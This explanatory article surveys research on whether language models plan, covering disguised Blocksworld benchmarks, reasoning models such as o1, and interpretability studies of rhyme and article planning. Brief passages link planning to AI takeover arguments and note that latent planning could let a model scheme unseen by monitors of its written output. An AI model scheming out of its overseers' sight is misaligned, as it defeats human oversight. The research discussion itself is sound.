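# Whether language models plan ahead, and how reasoning models changed the answer

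## What planning is, and three ways to produce a plan

Planning means choosing present actions because of where a sequence of actions will lead. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether these models can plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan on their own, and reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans in their tests ran without errors and reached the goal. By 2026 the results looked different. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a paper later updated with newer models, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set 360 problems in the style of an international competition for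 planning software. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best specialised program in the comparison solved 234. Better models have settled part of the dispute, but the rest persists because researchers have used "planning" to describe tests of very different things, from block puzzles and rhymes to work that lasts for days.

Arguments that AI systems could irreversibly take control from humans (a takeover) usually assume that those systems can carry out long plans despite opposition. A firm finding that language models cannot plan would therefore weaken these arguments. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) joked that people could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem.

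### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each forward pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token is the last word of a proverb or the first move in a hard puzzle.

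*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) collects the usual reasons for expecting no foresight from this process. An informal one compares the model to an "improv artist", because people imagine a plan, revise it and backtrack before they act, and the basic design of a language model doesn't provide for that. Another is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer is entirely right with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and longer answers fare worse. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues also argued that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same time to produce each token even though some problems take far longer to solve than others.

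The argument from errors is weaker than it looks. Bachmann and Nagarajan pointed out that it concerns the execution of a plan. A model might favour a sensible next step almost every time and still slip somewhere in a long answer, in which case a second program that catches the slip and backs up could recover a good plan. Defenders of next-token prediction can also appeal to the chain rule of probability:

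P(r₁, r₂, r₃) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A good enough next-token predictor can therefore reproduce any distribution over texts, including texts by careful planners. But Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the real danger in training, which may not find such a predictor. The model always sees the correct earlier tokens during training, and it may learn to rely on them instead of looking ahead.

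The objection about computing time holds for a single token, but it is much weaker when a model writes thousands of tokens before its answer, because every forward pass can use what the earlier ones produced.

### Why next-token training can reward preparation

Sometimes the right next token depends on a later one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, many unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

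Training can also reward preparation that doesn't help predict the next token. Later forward passes can use the internal activity of earlier ones, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total prediction error across all positions in a text. If some computation at the tenth token doesn't help predict the eleventh but lowers the error at the thirtieth, training will tend to strengthen it.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called this pre-caching. They contrasted it with breadcrumbs, in which the information most useful for the next token also happens to be useful later. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" networks, in which errors at later positions could not influence the computation at earlier ones. If a myopic network performs about as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching contributes little to the ordinary network's performance.

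The first experiment used an artificial number task in which the correct output sometimes depended on a function of each of the ten preceding inputs. A small network cannot compute all ten values at the last moment, so it has to work out each one in advance. Ordinary networks had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, so they learned almost nothing. The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. Small models such as GPT-2 seemed to rely mostly on breadcrumbs, but pre-caching grew with size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is still tiny by later standards.

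So the training objective allows models to learn foresight, and how much they learn depends on the task and the size of the network. This foresight can be hard to detect from a model's output alone. Researchers at Anthropic set out to show that the company's model Claude did not plan its rhymes, but reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it did.

### What a reasoning model adds

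A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then published a detailed method for training one.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Nothing in the reward concerned the content of the reasoning. The training procedure then compared each attempt's reward with the others in its group:

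advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If all 16 attempts have the required format and 4 are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. During training, the model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches that the developers had not prescribed.

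The important change for planning is that a model no longer has to answer with its first idea. It can write down a candidate plan, trace its consequences, find the step that fails and try something else. But text that looks like this process doesn't prove that the process took place. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, stressed that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that the written steps are correct, or that the answer follows from them. They especially cautioned against reading a sudden "aha" in the text as a moment of insight. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points to evidence that training on nonsensical written reasoning can still improve results. The same paper describes an unresolved argument over whether reasoning models are still "just" next-token predictors.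 They do still produce text one token at a time, but we can infer little from that about what the text can accomplish.

### Classical planning

To test planning cleanly, researchers need problems whose answers they can check. Classical planning supplies them. The task is to find a sequence of actions from a known start to a stated goal, in a world where every action has fixed and certain effects. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, give the standard formal definition. Leaving aside the costs of actions, a problem consists of:

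- a set of states S, one for each way the world could be;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function f, where f(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is impossible there;
- an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G.

A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ. It is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one leads to a state in G.

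Nobody writes out all the states by hand, since even small problems can have millions. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes a state by the facts true in it. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Below is an action for a toy world of blocks on a table, in a form close to the one in *Planning by Rewriting* (2011). It moves block x from wherever it rests (z) onto block y:

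```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y ?z)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (clear ?y) (on ?x ?z))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?z)
               (not (on ?x ?z)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A block is "clear" when nothing sits on top of it. The preconditions require x and y to be clear and x to be on z. After the action, x is on y, z is clear, and y is no longer clear. A complete version would also require x, y and z to be different. A second action, unstack, moves a block to the table.

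Checking a plan is mechanical. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) explain in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* that one follows the actions in order, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, and checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. Researchers can also generate new problems of any size, which makes it less likely that the same problem appeared in a model's training data. The world in these problems is very orderly, however, with nothing hidden, no actions that fail by chance, and nobody else moving the blocks.

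### Three ways to solve one puzzle

Suppose blocks A and C are on the table and block B is on C. The goal is a single tower with A on B and B on C, so two of the three blocks are already in place.

**Explicit search** generates several possible continuations, evaluates them and chooses among them. From the starting arrangement there are three legal moves: A onto B, B onto A, and B onto the table. C cannot move because B is on top of it. A search program works out the arrangement each move would produce and scores it, perhaps by counting the goal facts that do not yet hold. Moving B onto A or onto the table takes it off C and scores 2. Moving A onto B scores 0 because both goal facts then hold, so the program chooses that move and has a one-move plan.

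On a larger problem it would continue, each time taking the most promising arrangement on its list, generating the successors and discarding any it had seen before. Chen and colleagues call this greedy best-first search. The scoring rule matters more as problems grow, because three blocks allow only 13 arrangements but ten allow about 59 million.

**Amortized planning** produces a good action directly from a rule learned in training, without comparing alternatives when it acts. A network that has seen many block puzzles might have learned a rule like "if the lower part of the goal tower is in place, add the next block". Given this puzzle, it outputs "A onto B". The search program gives the same answer, but the network did not evaluate moving B.

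Such rules can be surprisingly strong. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chess positions that a conventional search program had evaluated. The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans, with no explicit search during play. The system still compares moves, because the network scores each legal move once and the software plays the highest scorer, but it doesn't explore the sequences that might follow. Another version outputs a move directly.

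A **retrieved plan template** is a familiar plan outline, recalled from training and filled in with the details of the present problem. A well-known outline for block puzzles is to put every block on the table, then build upward. Here it gives three moves: B to the table, B back onto C, and A onto B. The first two moves cancel out, but the plan is valid, and the same outline solves every puzzle of this type. It also avoids the need to find the shortest plan, which is NP-hard (no known method does it quickly in every case as the number of blocks grows).

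Kambhampati did much to shape the idea that language models work from templates, describing their operation as "approximate retrieval". He argued that planning requires both relevant knowledge, such as what the actions do and which recipes people usually follow, and the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. A model with only the knowledge can produce a plausible outline for a wedding, but the steps may conflict when somebody tries to carry it out.

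The number of moves in a plan depends on what counts as an action. In many versions of the puzzle, including the one in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025), a robot hand picks up a block and puts it down in separate actions. The two plans then take two and six actions instead of one and three.

The line between a learned rule and a recalled template is blurry, and some of the dispute is about where to draw it. Kambhampati regards training on solved planning problems as converting planning into retrieval from memory. Ruoss and colleagues argue that memory cannot explain their chess result, because virtually every new game reaches positions that were absent from the training data. A planner can also combine methods. *Planning by Rewriting* describes one that starts from an easily found plan, like the table-first plan, and searches for changes that improve it.

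### What a valid plan leaves open

If all three blocks start on the table instead, search finds a two-move plan, B onto C and then A onto B. The learned rule gives the same two moves, and so does the template, because there are no stacks to take apart. A validity check accepts the plan in each case but doesn't show which method produced it.

Occasionally the plan itself gives evidence of how it was produced. In the original puzzle, the three-move plan returns to the starting arrangement after its second move, so a search that discards repeated arrangements would never produce it. The one-move plan is less informative because it could come from search, a learned rule, or memory of an identical puzzle.

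Competition-style tests often make plan length irrelevant as a clue to the method, because they accept any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues scored models this way. When they read Gemini's written reasoning on block puzzles, they found that it often put every block on the table and rebuilt from there. This worked for scoring points, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have found a shorter plan. To identify the method, researchers need other evidence: how the model performs when they disguise the names in a problem or make it much larger, what it writes before its answer, and what happens inside the network.

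### Four separate questions

"Can language models plan?" runs together several questions, and experiments have mostly answered them one at a time.

1. *Can the model output a valid plan?* A checking program can decide this without any theory of how the model works.

2. *Does the model represent a future goal internally?* Researchers often look for an answer with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen warn against making too much of a success. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the numbers to come, yet continuing the series takes no planning.

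3. *Does that representation shape earlier steps?* Here researchers need a causal intervention: they change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was. In the accountant sentence, by contrast, suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen count only the second kind of case as latent planning, meaning planning that happens in the network's internal activity and never appears in the text. They also give a safety reason for caring about it, since a model that could plan this way might scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its written output.

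4. *Can the model pursue a goal over days, revising its plan as things go wrong?* The assumptions of classical planning no longer hold here. Actions fail, information is missing and other people have plans of their own.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Gemini solved 245 problems, which answers the first question but leaves the second and third open. A model's choice of "an" before "accountant" is good evidence on the third, but that plan extends only one word past the article. A model that passes all three tests might still lose track of its goal on the second day of a long job.

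## Block puzzles with disguised names: the case that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati's argument that language models cannot plan rests largely on block puzzles. His group at Arizona State University collected them in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of test problems introduced by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues. They objected that most claims about planning were based on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model has worked out a plan or remembered one.

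### How PlanBench works

A generator produces a random starting arrangement and a random goal in PDDL. Another program turns these into English with fixed sentence templates ("the red block is on top of the blue block"). The prompt lists the four possible actions and their rules, usually gives one solved example, and then states the new problem. The model writes its plan one action per line. Software translates the lines back into PDDL and passes them to VAL, a standard plan checker. If the software can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

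The puzzles are tiny. The main set has 600, each with three to five blocks and a shortest solution of 2 to 16 steps. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps. Five blocks can be arranged on the table in only 501 ways, so a search program can examine them all in an instant. The competition-style problems that Corrêa and colleagues later used have up to 477 blocks.

In one problem that GPT-4 solved, red stood on blue, yellow stood on orange, and the goal was to put orange on red. Four steps are enough: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 also unnecessarily took red off blue and put it on the table, but VAL accepted the six-step plan. The familiar table-first outline produces exactly this answer. A single example can't show that GPT-4 recalled that outline, but it illustrates why the group wanted a test that would separate recall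 from planning.

### The same puzzles in other words

Their solution was to change the names. In Mystery Blocksworld, unrelated words replace the name of every action and every fact:

| Ordinary meaning | Disguised name |
|---|---|
| pick up a block from the table | attack |
| take a block off another block | feast |
| put a block on the table | succumb |
| stack a block on another block | overcome |
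| the block is clear | province |
| the block is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand is holding the block | pain |
| one block is on another | craves |

The prompt then lists three facts that must be true before an object can be attacked: province object, planet object, and harmony. Attacking the object makes "pain object" true and the other three false. These are the ordinary rules for picking up a block. If b is on c and the goal is to put c on b, the plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b.

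A second version replaces the words with random strings such as "u64y1a9apusmslxb", which have no everyday meaning that could mislead or help a model.

Neither version makes any difference to a symbolic planner, a program that works directly on the PDDL description. Such a program only checks whether the symbols in an action's preconditions match the symbols in the current state. In the notation for classical planning, let r be the renaming, and let f and f′ be the transition functions before and after it. Then

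f′(r(s), r(a)) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is therefore valid in the original puzzle exactly when r(a₁), …, r(aₙ) is valid in the disguised one. The two puzzles have the same states, the same dead ends and the same shortest solutions. The idea is older than language models. According to Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the 1998 planning competition to check that the programs worked on any domain.

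Language models reacted very differently. With one solved example in the prompt, Valmeekam and colleagues recorded these numbers of valid plans out of 600:

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| InstructGPT-3.5 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |

Without the example, GPT-4 solved 210 ordinary puzzles, one with misleading words and none with random strings. The next generation improved mainly on the ordinary version. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 of the 600 ordinary puzzles without an example, the best result among the standard models, but only 5 of the disguised ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 329 ordinary puzzles and no disguised ones.

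### The argument from approximate retrieval

Kambhampati thought these scores were what approximate retrieval would produce. A language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word from pieces of many texts, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model can therefore write a plan that nobody has written before without having derived it from the rules. He compared the problem to a job interview. The first candidate to hear the question "Why are manhole covers round?" had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate practised on old interview questions.

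Renaming is meant to remove the benefit of practice. The disguised prompt still contains all the rules, so scores should stay about the same if models derive plans from those rules, but collapse if they rely on remembered text about blocks and stacking. GPT-4's score fell from 210 to 1 when the names were disguised.

Several other results fit the same explanation:

- GPT-4 was not reliably better at puzzles with short solutions, although short plans are usually easier to find by search.
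- When the group gave GPT-4 a sequence of legal actions and asked for the resulting arrangement, it was right in only 191 of 600 cases. A system that can't trace the consequences of actions is unlikely to be choosing its actions by tracing them.
- About 39% of GPT-4's plans failed even under very forgiving rules, which ignored all preconditions and every fact that an action makes false. These plans did not merely break a rule on the way to the goal, since they never reached it.
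- The group put a dictionary in the prompt ("'Planet object a' is another way of saying 'block A is on the table'") and suggested that GPT-4 translate the puzzle, solve it and translate the answer back. It still solved only 10%.

Additional training did not solve the problem either. After training on 1,000 solved block puzzles, GPT-3 solved 122 of 600 ordinary ones. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained specifically to write plans that scored 0% on disguised block puzzles. It tended to ignore the new rules and answer with the original block actions, which is strong evidence of retrieval.

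### Models propose, programs check

Kambhampati and colleagues still saw a use for language models in planning. They proposed LLM-Modulo, an arrangement in which the model writes a candidate plan and a set of other programs checks it. For a PDDL problem, the main checker can be VAL. If the plan fails, a controller sends the model a new prompt, which may just ask for another attempt or may list every error. The loop ends when all the required checkers accept a plan or the attempts run out.

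Any plan this loop produces is correct, as long as the checker has an accurate description of the world. But the loop may not produce a plan, because the model may never suggest a correct one.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried the loop on problems that GPT-4 had already failed, 50 from each domain, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 solved 41 of the block puzzles, after fewer than four rounds on average, and 35 of the problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, but only 5 of the disguised block puzzles. Its plans also helped LPG, a program that repairs faulty plans. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps to find a correct plan when it started from GPT-4's, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. On disguised puzzles, starting from GPT-4's plan gave no advantage (16.1 steps against 15.8).

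Asking the model to check its own work was much less successful. Kambhampati's group tested this on graph colouring, where neighbouring points in a network must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at recognising correct colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it passed over correct answers it had already found.

The loop is a crude explicit search in which the model generates candidates and the checker evaluates them. The group claimed that a language model could not do both.

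### What failure under renaming shows

To solve a disguised puzzle, a model must work out what the strange words mean from the rules, keep those meanings in mind while the ordinary ones interfere, and then plan. The argument from renaming assumes that a model that could plan would also cope with the new names. Without that assumption, a low score doesn't show whether the model failed to handle the names or failed to plan.

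Misleading words do more than hide the structure of a puzzle. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no answers to the disguised problems because its safety filter rated them as possibly dangerous. That result reflects the use of words like "attack" and "pain", so it isn't evidence about whether the model can plan.

The group tested people only on the ordinary version, and there seem to be no published human scores on the disguised puzzles to compare with the models' results. On the ordinary version, 39 of 50 participants produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The participants had some help with the format. According to an early version of the study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they first wrote a plan freely and then matched each step to a list of possible actions. Many people would probably struggle with disguised steps such as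 "feast object b from object c", at least without pen and paper, but that would not mean they can't plan.

The dictionary experiment, which gave GPT-4 the meanings, is the best reply to this objection, but it is not a complete one. GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the ordinary puzzles, so even perfect translation would have brought it to about 35%, and it had to translate in both directions. Another result is harder to reconcile with the retrieval account than Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledged. When the solved example in the prompt included the state before and after every action, GPT-4's score on the disguised puzzles rose from 26 to 54 out of 600, while its score on the ordinary ones barely changed (206 to 214). They did not consider this a significant improvement. With hindsight, it was an early sign that writing out intermediate states helps most when familiar words are missing.

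A later experiment varied the amount of renaming. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave 40 block puzzles to Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard model that they instructed to reason through the states. They then replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones:

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
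| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Since the puzzles stayed the same, the drop of 27.5 points must come from the wording. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. The sample is small and the puzzles are easy, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a model whose success depended entirely on familiar names should have scored far below the 40% this one achieved.

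Renaming is a good test of whether a model depends on familiar language, and GPT-4 plainly did, but it is a weaker test of whether a model can plan. The case that GPT-4 cannot plan is still fairly strong, because GPT-4 also failed to predict the results of actions and gained little from the dictionary. These two failures provide much of the evidence that people usually attribute to the renaming result alone.

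### o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. Within a week Valmeekam and colleagues had run it on PlanBench, along with the smaller o1-mini. They compared both with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program:

| 600 puzzles, no solved example | o1-preview | o1-mini | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 97.8% | 56.6% | 100% |
| Misleading words | 52.8% | 19.1% | 100% |
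| Random strings | 37.3% | not tested | 100% |

o1 nearly solved the ordinary puzzles. Its scores on the disguised ones mattered more, because standard models had stayed close to zero on them for two years. The group worried that the "attack" and "feast" version might have leaked into o1's training data, so they generated new random strings for the names and used a new prompt format. o1's score fell again, to 37.3%, but earlier models had scored zero.

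The group also found that o1-preview did worse on larger puzzles. It solved 23.6% of 110 puzzles that used the ordinary names and had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps. Most of the puzzles it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The decline may have occurred partly because longer plans are harder to find and leave more room for slips. The amount of reasoning that o1-preview wrote also stopped growing on harder problems, as if it had a cap, and the group acknowledged that this may have lowered its scores.

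o1-preview had more trouble with impossible problems. The group made 100 puzzles unsolvable by adding a condition to each goal. Under the ordinary names, o1-preview correctly called 27% unsolvable. For 19% it returned an empty plan without an explanation, and for the other 54% it wrote a full plan that could not work. With random strings as names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. It defended some of its wrong answers, in one case by counting block a as being on block c because a was on b and b was on c.

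Fast Downward makes no such mistakes and costs almost nothing to run. It took 0.265 seconds per puzzle on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on the ordinary puzzles, about 150 times as long, and 111 seconds on the random strings. A hundred puzzles cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. In 2024, Fast Downward was clearly the better choice for anyone who already had a problem in PDDL. The comparison is less informative about messier problems, which somebody must turn into PDDL before Fast Downward can work on them.

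In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) raised o1-preview's score on the larger puzzles from about 24% to 98.2% by adding an external checker. The model could evidently produce correct long plans, but it often failed to detect that its first one was wrong.

### From approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning

After the tests, Valmeekam and colleagues still called standard language models approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". Their own argument left them little choice, because they had treated scores that collapse under renaming as evidence of retrieval, and o1-preview's scores fell a long way without collapsing. They kept the word "approximate" because o1's answers still weren't guaranteed to be correct.

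They also guessed at how o1 worked, since OpenAI had not published the details. They suggested that reinforcement learning might have taught it which steps of written reasoning tend to be useful, much as the Go program AlphaGo learned which moves to play, and that it might also have tried several lines of reasoning before answering. They concluded that o1 was fundamentally different from earlier language models.

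*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, on 300 four-block puzzles in 15 different disguises. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those in the original "attack" and "feast" disguise. Its scores across the disguises ranged from 5% to 47%. The sets of names that lowered its scores most had a coherent meaning of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest", while unconnected words did less damage. Since all the disguises hide the same puzzles, much of the variation in scores reflects interference from the words.

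They then recorded the model's internal activity whenever it wrote the name of an action. Early in the written reasoning, "attack" and its counterparts in the other disguises produced rather different patterns of activity. The patterns became more alike over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, and their similarity levelled off around the point where the model moved from examining single actions to chaining them together. The model seemed to be developing a representation of "picking up a block" that did not depend on the word for it.

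To test whether this mattered for solving the puzzles, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the late patterns for each action over many disguises and inserted the averages early in the reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to about ten percentage points for some disguises and by less on average. Adding random noise to the early layers also helped, probably because it blurred the misleading meanings. This complicates the result, but in later layers the averaged patterns worked better than noise.

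This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only recalls plans attached to familiar words. It doesn't show how the model chooses its plan once it has worked out what "attack" does. The model might search, or it might put every block on the table and rebuild. In one disguise made of random strings, it recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the names and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Random names therefore don't reliably rule out recall, which could also have contributed to the 40% that Qwen 2.5-72B scored with all its names replaced.

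The same study also makes the two kinds of model look less distinct. When the researchers ran QwQ's written reasoning through the ordinary model QwQ was built from, that model's internal patterns converged in much the same way. The ordinary model could already adapt to new meanings, but it did not write the long text in which to use them. DeepSeek's published method also suggests that the two kinds are less distinct, because it adds no separate search program.

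### Kambhampati's position since o1

Kambhampati has not withdrawn the claim that standard language models can't plan by themselves. The 2024 paper on o1 repeats it in its title but leaves the question open for reasoning models. His group's later work focuses on how much reasoning models cost and how reliable they are. Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, extended the o1 tests to DeepSeek-R1. They argued that other ways of using computing time on an answer could match o1 at the same price, and that o1 itself improved as part of a larger system.

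By 2025 his sharpest criticism was of the models' written reasoning. He returned to the subject in July 2026 with an invited talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, at a workshop on planning and language models. The programme lists the talk without an abstract, so it doesn't show whether he now thinks reasoning models can plan. Since 2024 he has clearly accepted that retrieval alone doesn't explain their scores. He still objects that their plans come without guarantees and that their written reasoning may not mean what it appears to mean, and both objections could be right even if the models do plan.

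## Rhyming couplets: evidence that a model chooses a word before it writes the line

PlanBench tests plans that a model writes out, but other researchers have looked inside the network for plans that never appear in the text. Their best-known evidence comes from rhyming couplets. The last word of a couplet must rhyme with the end of the first line and make sense in the second. A model could write a plausible second line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, but then no rhyming word might fit. It could instead choose the last word first and then write a line that leads to it.

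### The carrot and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A network's activity is hard to interpret because each neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. So the team trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. The researchers could then trace which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Because the imitation is imperfect, the trace is only a hypothesis about the real model. They tested it by changing the real model's activity and observing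 what the model wrote.

The trace led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which rhyme with it. Those word features later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

The interventions supported this account:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model became much more likely to end on another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
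- They suppressed both candidate words and strengthened a feature for "green", trying this at one token after another. It changed the ending only at the line break.
- The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more likely, by way of features for comparisons. Without them, the model chose a phrase that led naturally to "habit".
- In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

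One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without an injected word, the model's second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The injected word overrode the rhyme both times, but the model wrote a new line to suit it. Other results were clumsier, such as a poem about a bot named Claude that continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

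Injection shows that the model can use a planned word when somebody supplies one. Suppression is better evidence of what the model normally does, because it removes a word the model planned by itself. Both results come from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They present the couplet as proof that the mechanism exists and don't estimate how often the model uses it.

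### Why reading a future word is weaker evidence

A probe is much cheaper than this kind of tracing, and it can seem to show far more planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded the activity of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at the end of the prompt, before they had written anything. They then trained probes to predict six properties of the coming answer:

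- its length;
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution;
- the animal that would appear in a story;
- the option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether it would take the factually right side on a disputed statement.

The probes beat chance on all six properties. On the properties that the team compared across model sizes, the probes were more accurate for larger models within each family. They also predicted answer length better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

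However, the prompt already determines much of what these probes predict. A simple question usually gets a short answer, so a probe that detects simple questions can predict length without detecting a plan. Similarly, a probe that predicts wrong answers is probably detecting that the question is hard, since a model presumably doesn't plan to answer incorrectly.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a causal test on the story animals. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. On Llama-3 8B, the only model both studies tested, their probe worked about as well as the original, scoring 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then took pairs of prompts that had led to different animals and copied the activity at the last token of the first prompt into the second, in every layer. If the probe had found the model's choice of animal, the second story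 should have switched to the first story's animal. That happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and usually the animal didn't change at all.

This doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, because the researchers left the earlier part of each prompt untouched and the model could have worked out the animal again from there. But the story evidently didn't depend much on the information the probe had read. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. In one, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but that description would fit many other animals.

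### Two conditions for planning

From the rabbit experiment, Hanna and Ameisen derived a stricter definition of latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
2. *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

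The names are slightly confusing because both conditions concern words the model has yet to write. "Backward" means working back from the goal to the steps before it. In Claude's couplet, the "rabbit" features meet the first condition because suppressing them changes the last word. They meet the second because they also help to produce "like". A probe can't show that either condition is met.

A sentence that should continue with "an accountant" is a small test of planning, because the right article depends on the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen built 458 such sentences about professions and objects, 105 of which needed "an". In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" are active before the article and activate other features that promote "an". When the model had correctly chosen "an", suppressing these planning features made it do worse. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them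 by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. None of these changes had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because the model chooses the more common article by default.

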